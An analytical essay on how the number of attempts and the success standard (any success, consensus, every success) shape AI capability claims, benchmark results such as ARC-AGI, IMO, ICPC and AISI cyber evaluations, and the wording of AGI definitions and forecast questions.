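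OpenAI's October 2026 results have the same status. Its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which a well-known logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Both results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI dated the discovery of the first proof to October 18, but a date doesn't show how many copies of a model worked on the problem, or for how long.

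The refutation offers slightly more evidence about success rates, because Anthropic posted its own refutation that month and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. Two companies' systems solved the same problem, so a success rate of one in a million looks less likely, though each company could have made a great many attempts.

Companies also choose which problems to announce. If a company's models tried 100 open problems and solved three, the company could publish three valid proofs, and those proofs would not show that the models had failed on the other 97.

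### Two simulated network attacks

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, it reports the number of attempts. In April 2026, AISI announced in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these takeovers. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

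The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts, so the announcement relies on the any-success standard. Based on these attempts, the estimated pass@3 is 71% and the estimated pass^3 is under 1%. On average, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It had also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. By the any-success standard, only the second result was new. The success rate on the first simulation had apparently doubled, but a gap at least this large would occur 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

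The December announcement makes a stronger claim. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, with better security and no planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

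At least for GPT-6.2 Astra, this result meets the pass^k standard, which requires every attempt to succeed, for up to 12 attempts. However, a model with a 78% success rate would still have a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The word "completed" also matters. It is reasonable to leave out a run cut short by a server crash, but a run in which the model runs out of time or money should count as a failure. If GPT-6 Astra had started 12 runs and the unfinished one had run out of time or money, its success rate would be 92%, but its estimated pass^8 would be 33% and its estimated pass^12 would be zero.

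All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into 12 different ones. The setup also limits what the result shows, and more attempts wouldn't change that. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended.

The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from a single run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run is useful for judging how soon a network could fall, but the median is a better guide to the usual time and cost of an attack.

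Majority voting doesn't naturally apply to these tests, because a system can usually check whether it has gained control of a network. If failures have no consequences, it can keep trying until it succeeds. This was the case in AISI's April simulation, where setting off a security alert carried no penalty.

Other reports on cyber abilities mix standards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks "at least once". The second figure depends on the number of attempts, so it can be high even if the success rate per attempt is low. If every task had the same success rate, a rate of 38% would be enough to solve about 20 of them with five attempts each, and 21% would be enough with ten.

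### ARC-AGI's two guesses and its human baseline

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests designed by the AI researcher François Chollet and run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

AI systems may submit two answers for each new grid and get credit if either is right, which is pass@2 applied to submitted answers. The second answer helps when the examples fit more than one rule, but it barely helps a random guesser, because even a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colors in a billion ways.

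The rule limits only the number of submissions, so a system may generate thousands of candidate grids and submit the two most common. As with Grok 4 Heavy, the score then measures the whole system.

The human baseline depends just as much on the rule for giving credit. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how people did on the evaluation set of the first version, ARC-AGI-1:

| Guesses per task | Average person | Tasks solved by at least one person |
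|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

"Humans can solve nearly all of these tasks" and "the average person solves 60% of them" are both true, because the first statement applies the any-success standard to a group of people, counting a task as solved if at least one of them solves it.

The second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), formally adopts the group standard. A task could advance only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within their first two attempts. Between two and ten people tried each of the final tasks, and each was solved by at least two of them, but only 75% of human attempts at these tasks succeeded. That figure needs care because the researchers counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, even if the person then gave up.

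If 30% of people can solve a task, there is an 85% chance that at least two out of ten testers will. A benchmark that requires two successes per task is 100% solvable by humans even if hardly any individual could get a perfect score.

Pooling raises machines' scores too. In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that the entries together solved 49%. Comparing one machine with a pool of people therefore favors the people.

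The pool is useful for choosing tasks, because a puzzle that two people with no special training can solve probably isn't broken, as some of the tasks released in τ-bench and FrontierMath were. But the average person is a better standard for judging whether a machine has reached human level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the 75% success rate of human attempts but below the pool's 100%.

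### o3 with six samples and with 1,024

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to pass the nominal human baseline on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested a preview version on 100 tasks that it had kept private. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives scores of 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, where a sample is one internal run of the model.

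The second configuration used 172 times as much computing power as the first and made 1,024 samples instead of six, about 171 times as many, so nearly all the extra power must have gone into making more samples. Both configurations used the same model, so the 12-point gain came from repetition. The share of unsolved tasks fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. On average, each doubling of the number of samples removed only about 9% of the remaining failures.

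The 87.5% score belongs with the consensus standard, loosened slightly by a second guess. The system could submit only two answers per task and had no answer key, so it had to choose them from its 1,024 samples by a vote or some other method. Under the any-success standard, pass@1,024, the score could only have been the same or higher.

Chollet reported both scores at the time, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. He noted that o3 achieved only the lower score within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and that it had trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks.

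o3 reached 88% at a cost that Chollet and colleagues put at about $20,000 per task, but they report that the version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. Someone who heard only the first score would have been misled about the released product. Fewer samples explain only part of the difference, because the released model was also a different version.

### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

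GPT-6.2 Astra also has two ARC-AGI scores, but they come from different setups rather than different numbers of attempts. In November 2026, it scored 100% on the third version of the test with one setup and 70.3% with the other.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Its score measures efficiency as well as success. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the basic formula is:

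level score = (h/a)²

The formula limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human baseline, and later levels of a game count for more than early ones. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and the foundation stops it at five times as many, when the score would be 4%. Every wasted action lowers the score, including those spent trying things at random, whereas pass@k ignores failures before the first success. Reasoning and retries inside the model don't count as long as they don't affect the game.

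A system could score 70.3% in several ways. For example, it could finish every level with 19% more actions than the baseline, or it could match the baseline in 70.3% of the games and fail the first level of all the others.

The human baseline again comes from a pool. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of finishers is even. People who didn't finish the level don't affect the baseline.

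ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor with both setups. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. Testing with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model could reuse earlier work.

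OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

When *ARC-AGI-3* appeared, the foundation allowed no special setups on the official leaderboard because a setup can contain human knowledge about the games. The concern was reasonable, since one hand-built setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another.

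The adapter is easier to defend because it contains no strategy for the games. It gives the model a memory of its earlier thinking, which any human player has. The 100% score therefore seems a fair description of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when used as its developer intends. The 70.3% score is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models under the same conditions.

Announcements tend to feature the higher number. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Choosing the setup with the adapter added 37 points. Choosing the best reasoning setting added another point or so, since with the adapter the model scored 99.9% at "high", 98.6% at "max" and 98.4% at "medium".

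At scores this close to 100%, the standards hardly differ. If a model completed games 99.9% of the time on average over many runs, its pass^8 would be at least 99.2%, however its failures were distributed.

### Mathematics and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, and grades one written solution to each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its system had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and former medalists marked OpenAI's.

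Google DeepMind said that its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several possible solutions in parallel before giving an answer. A simple majority vote doesn't work for written proofs, so the system needs some way of judging or combining them. It then submits one solution without access to the grades. These results therefore meet both the consensus standard and the any-success standard. The systems might have scored higher under the any-success standard if an earlier draft contained a proof of the sixth problem.

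A year later, the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned a perfect score.

A perfect score on a six-problem exam is evidence of reliability across different problems, which repeated attempts at one problem can't provide. A system with a 61% chance of solving each problem would get all six right only about 5% of the time. But a company whose system did badly has little reason to announce it. If ten systems each had a 50% chance of solving each problem, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of them got all six right.

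The rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals apply the any-success standard. The organizers run each submitted program on hidden tests, and a team whose program fails may submit another. If the team eventually solves the problem, each failed submission adds 20 minutes to its total time, which is used only to break ties between teams that solve the same number of problems.

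At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs, and that the experimental model chose which to submit. Eleven problems took one submission each, and the hardest took nine.

On first submissions alone, the system would have solved 11 problems, the same as the best human team's final total. The comparison with people is still fair, because the human teams could resubmit too. For a programmer without access to the hidden tests, 11 out of 12 is the more relevant figure, because they would have to rely on the system's first choice, which was wrong for the hardest problem. The contest, like the IMO papers, gives no direct estimate of pass^k.

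In the table below, "settled answer" means one that the system chose without an answer key.

| Claim | Known attempts | What chose the result | Standard met | Under the other standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | One success, at least one earlier failure | Lean, with a mathematician guiding the search | Any success | Also a settled answer, thanks to Lean; no evidence on every success |
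| OpenAI's proofs, October 2026 | At least one success each | Lean | Any success | Same as above |
| First completed network attack, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Test environment | Any success | Fails every success; voting doesn't apply |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's network attacks, December 2026 | 12 of 12 | No selection needed | Every success, on one network | Meets any success; voting doesn't apply |
| "Humans solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-2 | 2 to 10 people per task | Best results in the group | Any success, with two solvers required | 75% of individual attempts |
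| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% | 1,024 samples, two guesses | The system, without the key | Settled answer, with a second guess | Any success the same or higher; every success unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 100% or 70.3% | Same rules for both scores | No selection among attempts | Efficiency score, outside all three | Little difference at 100%; unknown at 70.3% |
| IMO gold-medal scores, 2025 | One solution per problem | The system, without the grades | Settled answer | Any success the same or higher; every success unknown |
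| OpenAI at the ICPC, 12 of 12, 2025 | 20 submissions for 12 problems | The system, then hidden tests | Any success | 11 of 12 on first submissions; every success unknown |

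## Which standard definitions and forecast questions use

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task people can, usually describe what a system "can" do, as do forecasting questions about when AGI will arrive. Few of them specify the number of attempts. Wording about whether a system can ever do something tends to imply the any-success standard, since one success is enough. A high success rate is the more likely standard when the wording is about replacing a worker, because an employer also pays for the failures.

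### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, runs two of the best-known questions about AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one is about the first "general" system. In October 2025, the forecasters' central estimate was October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one.

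Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the rules of the easier question. A single system has to meet four criteria:

- It can "reliably" pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to.
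- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

"Reliably" suggests repeated success, but the rules don't give a number. The Winograd criterion is an average over questions. The game criterion requires only one full exploration. Practice is limited to 100 hours, but a laboratory could train 20 agents for 100 hours each and present the best one.

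The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that an existing system meets the criteria. Either way, the developers can choose which results to show. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he picks decide by vote.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion except the game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires one system to meet all four criteria. Mollick's count applies the any-success standard to a group of models, as ARC-AGI-2's human baseline does to a group of people. A newer model can very likely match GPT-3 and GPT-4 on their two criteria, but someone still has to show it.

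In *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong user argues that reliably passing the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent.

The harder question explicitly mixes standards, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its rules for a betting market. The system must "reliably" pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, but the next lines accept a single demonstration. A single demonstration is also enough for the robotics criterion, assembling a model Ferrari. For programming, the system must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark. The rules specify top-1 accuracy and exclude top-k accuracy, which counts the best of k programs, as pass@k does.

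This difference exists because running thousands of programming problems costs little, while repeating a two-hour test with several judges and human participants is expensive. But an AI can pass a single test by luck. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a similar test, which an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of getting this rating from each judge, independently. It would pass a test with three judges 22% of the time and at least one of ten such tests 91% of the time.

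The last criterion concerns MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Manifold's copy requires an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records Metaculus's own version as of March 2026, which requires only the average. A model that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 30% in the other would average about 91%, so it would meet Metaculus's requirement but not Manifold's.

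### "Capable of passing"

Some questions can resolve without a public success. Samotsvety dates AGI to when someone develops a system "capable of passing" its test, and Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which such a system exists. These rules allow a system to count before anyone has tested it, which makes sense if the aim is to date the capability rather than its announcement. But there is no agreed success rate at which a system counts as "capable", so whoever resolves the question has to choose one. Manifold's market also refers to two different sets of proposed testing criteria.

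Questions about programming benchmarks are more precise. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) specifies that the AI must solve the problems "on its first try", and Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy* (2022), a question about the easiest APPS problems, names its metric in the title. Several of the proposed questions in *Long list of AI questions* specify pass@1. Manifold's *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%* lets the model generate any number of programs but submit at most ten per problem, so the system narrows the programs to ten and the tests identify any correct ones. The question writers could copy these metrics from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, but nobody has defined a comparable metric for "general intelligence".

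### Definitions that compare AI with people

Google DeepMind's best-known definition, from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), ranks systems against people. A system is "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The comparison group for each task includes only people who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

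The paper doesn't give a number of attempts, and different parts of it support different standards. One of its principles is to focus on "potential, not deployment", so it is enough to show that a system can perform the tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone uses it for work. That tends to support the any-success standard. But Morris and colleagues reject the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, arguing that a model that is "not reliably correct" at programming or mathematics doesn't perform well enough.

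The number of attempts can decide which level a model reaches. Suppose the median skilled adult solves eight problems out of ten, and a model solves each problem 60% of the time, so it averages six. If testers let the model take the whole test five times and keep its best score, it has a 60% chance of reaching eight. If they instead keep the best of five attempts at each problem, its average score rises to 9.9. The comparison is fair only if the model and the people get the same number of attempts.

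*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, comes closer to requiring this. Its framework scores a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, by the percentage of a sample of adults it beats on each. People and systems take the tests under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The framework tests the system as a whole, so a product that votes over 100 internal attempts would count as making one attempt.

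The framework lists variation between runs as a source of uncertainty, along with poor tasks and tests that measure the wrong thing. This is the right treatment if the goal is an accurate average, but even an accurate average doesn't show how consistent a system is. Burnell and colleagues consider it critical to test a system separately on the actual work before anyone deploys it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its AGI Score gives equal weight to ten areas of ability, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received the maximum score in mathematics and zero in storing new long-term memories. The score includes partial credit, but a system must solve every kind of task in the ten areas to reach 100%.

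The definition consists of task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed test, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that anyone can assess a system by hand. Whoever runs the assessment therefore decides how many attempts to allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the definition for not establishing whether prompted performance is enough. This omission also affects the number of attempts, because a tester who may rephrase a request until it works effectively gets extra ones.

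Parts of the score do measure reliability. Four of the 100 points depend on a model not making things up, and GPT-5 got none of them. One memory task requires a system to apply a user's preferences consistently over time, without reminders. So a system that succeeds only occasionally couldn't reach 100%, even if the tester were lenient on the other tasks.

Gary Marcus's definition also requires reliability, along with resourcefulness, comparable to a person's. *Levels of AGI* lists the five tasks he proposed as a test, and according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a single system would have to succeed at three of them. The tasks include cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. "Arbitrary" and "without bugs" imply some reliability, but the test doesn't specify how many kitchens or programs the system may try.

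Two lesser-known proposals are stricter. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines a system's score for an ability as its lowest score on any test set for that ability, so the system must do well on every test set, though not necessarily on every repeated attempt. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. For example, a basic agent must use at least three tools with 60% success after mild changes to the task.

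### Definitions that require doing a job

OpenAI's charter, as METR quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify a success rate, but a system that does a job well once in ten tries doesn't outperform the person who holds that job, because someone would have to find the good result and deal with the other nine.

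The system may still fail sometimes, as people do. The acceptable failure rate depends on how serious the consequences are, so the success rate the charter implies differs from job to job.

However, a definition worded in economic terms doesn't necessarily require reliability. *Levels of AGI* describes a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. An AI that put all the money on a fair bet returning ten times the stake would have a 10% chance of passing on a single try and a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

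The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, is a more careful attempt to define a replacement for workers. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

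This wording limits attempts without setting a maximum number, because retries use time and computing power. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, has perfect tests, and tries again whenever it fails. It needs two attempts per task on average, so each attempt has to be 60 times as fast as the engineer. If it succeeds 80% of the time, 37.5 times as fast is enough.

To forecast the date, Lifland and Jurkovic also needed a success rate to use with METR's time horizons. They reasoned that an AI whose skills were as well balanced as those of a human workforce would need slightly less than 50% at the required task length. The AIs of 2025 were much more uneven. If one completed 40% of tasks within a person's time and budget, it would probably have completed only 45% to 50% with ten times as much time, so they might have required more than 90% from such an AI. They expected a superhuman coder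 to be better balanced than the AIs of 2025 and chose 80%. They call this choice highly uncertain, but it had the advantage that METR publishes figures for 80%.

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the forecast milestone by about ten months. This estimate uses the fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic cite and the 4.5-month doubling time they assumed.

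One of their two methods starts from scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where a model can make several runs and keep the best. They left out one task because models could too easily succeed at it by luck. They then estimated how much longer it would take before AI could work without such help. Jurkovic estimated that keeping the best run was worth four to eight months of progress, and Lifland guessed that removing both this and feedback during the task would add one to 18 months.

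Their central estimates were three and six months for the whole step from work with tests and clear instructions to work with vague goals. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18 months. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch argues that a system that scores highly on eight-hour tasks in a controlled environment might still be very far from doing the real job. The forecasters disagreed more about what a good benchmark score would mean for real work than about when AI would achieve one.

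### The Automated Coder and the expert survey

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the successor model, replaced the superhuman coder with the "Automated Coder" as its main milestone. A system meets this definition if an AI project that gave it 5% of the project's computing power and removed all human coders would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or a number of attempts. Failures count to the extent that they slow the project down, which is arguably what a definition of replacement should measure.

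Nobody is likely to run this experiment, so the forecasters still need a substitute measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. The choice of success rate also changed the forecast. The new model's median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old one's, and AI Futures Project attributes 0.6 years of that to slower growth than expected in 80% horizons, though it adds that this comparison ignores Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added two other measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because there is much less uncertainty about what speedup corresponds to an Automated Coder than about what time horizon does.

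A later milestone in the same model requires an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation. Jobs are a stricter unit than tasks. If every job had 20 tasks and an AI could do a random 95% of all tasks, it could do every task in only 36% of jobs.

AI Futures Project also cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about tasks and jobs separately. For machines that do every task better than people, without help, the median date was 2047. For the point at which machines could take over every job completely, it was 2116. Neither wording, as AI Futures Project reports it, includes a success rate. The 69-year gap looks more like a sign that the answers depend heavily on wording, because a machine that outperformed people at every possible task could presumably do every job. Some respondents may still have taken a task to mean a demonstration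 and an occupation to mean years of dependable work. Respondents also gave different answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year at a given probability.

| Definition or question | Attempts | What has to succeed | Threshold | Who selects the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not stated, except 100 hours of game practice | All four criteria, in one system | "Reliably"; 90%; 75th percentile; all 24 rooms | Developers; a panel of three in disputes |
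| Metaculus, general AI | One demonstration is enough for conversation and robotics; one attempt per programming problem | All four criteria, with averages for knowledge and programming | 90% for both averages | Developers; a panel of three in disputes |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Not stated | Most tasks | Median skilled adult | Not stated |
| AGI Score, 2025 | Not stated | Every kind of task, for 100% | Well-educated adult | Anyone who runs the assessment |
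| Superhuman coder | Any number within the time and computing limits | Coding tasks on average | 30 times the best engineer's speed; 80% success in the forecast | The system, as part of the work |
| Automated Coder | Any number within 5% of computing power | The project's coding as a whole | Output of all human coders | The system, as part of the work |
| Expert survey, 2023 | Not stated | Every task, or every occupation | Better than people, or full automation | Not stated |

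### Ten tasks at 80%

Suppose a forecast question resolves when an AI "can complete" ten tasks, and the best model succeeds 80% of the time on each. If the model gets one attempt per task, its chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%. If it gets five attempts per task and needs only one success, its chance is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, for each task and 99.7% for all ten. Two resolvers could reasonably disagree about whether the model can complete the tasks.

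The last column shows how far the resolution date could shift, measured from the date when the model's success rate is 80%. These figures are based on the assumptions that the model's failure rate halves every year and that the question resolves when the chance of passing reaches 50%.

| Rule for each task | Chance of passing all ten at 80% | Success rate needed for a 50% chance | Resolution date |
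|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.7% | 42% | 18 months earlier |
| At least three successes in five | 55% | 79% | 1 month earlier |
| One attempt, which must succeed | 11% | 93% | 19 months later |
| Five successes in five attempts | 0.001% | 98.6% | 46 months later |

The same wording could therefore resolve on dates more than five years apart. Slower progress or a longer task list would widen the gap. With 100 tasks and a 99% success rate on each, a model would complete the whole list in one pass 37% of the time. If the tester repeated each failed task once, that figure would rise to 99%. Whether retries are allowed therefore matters for the AGI Score, which reaches 100% only when a system solves everything on a long list.

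A question about the "first" system to do something comes even closer to counting any success. Even if the rules allow only one attempt per task, ten laboratories might each try the whole list once. If each had an 11% chance of passing, at least one would pass 68% of the time, and that laboratory would announce its result. To prevent this, a question has to require a second pass by the same system or name in advance the run that will count.

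### Disputes over wording

Traders on Manifold disagreed about which problems counted in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was based on a published exchange between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. One trader, Eric Neyman, thought that only a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems would count. Another replied that older problems should count too, because the original exchange mentioned the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and allowed someone to run the system until the end of 2025. If a system had an independent 20% chance of gold on each olympiad, it would have a 59% chance of gold on at least one of the four. A model is also more likely to have seen the solutions to older problems in training.

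Other objections concern who decides how a question resolves. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve to yes if industry experts agreed that AI had met Metaculus's criteria. One commenter refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. Another bet on "no" because the criteria require playing a game and require a unified system, the two conditions that someone reading loosely is most likely to overlook.

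A resolver can also look for the best example that anyone has produced. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checked a milestone for AI-made video. The AI models he consulted answered that video generators were very close to it, and one at first answered that they had already reached it. But when he asked for the best specific examples, the models returned only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Searching everything published is a generous version of the any-success standard, so finding no success is informative. If people had made 10,000 serious attempts and would have shared any success, finding none would suggest a success rate below about 0.03%.

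### The case for loose wording

Precise criteria can fail to capture what a question is meant to measure. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself could meet all of Metaculus's criteria. The market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and its few traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. A rule based on one person's judgment is easy to criticize, but it can take account of things that a list written years earlier left out.

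Loosely worded definitions also stay usable for longer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of tasks instead of fixing a dataset, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. The AI Futures Project never tied its definition of the Automated Coder to METR's tasks, so it could add new ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, though he also sees value in working out specific ones that will probably turn out wrong.

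Forecasts are hard to check when their terms are imprecise. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a probability of about 6% to a more precise version of that prediction, which its author had to write before he could judge it. He wished that Anthropic had been more specific. Someone who wrote a different version could defend a different probability.

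These are good arguments for leaving the choice of tasks open, since nobody can list in advance everything a general intelligence should be able to do, but they don't justify leaving out the number of attempts. A definition can specify in a single clause that each task gets one attempt, or that the system may submit ten answers, as the programming criterion in Metaculus's harder question shows. That clause doesn't go out of date when the tasks change.
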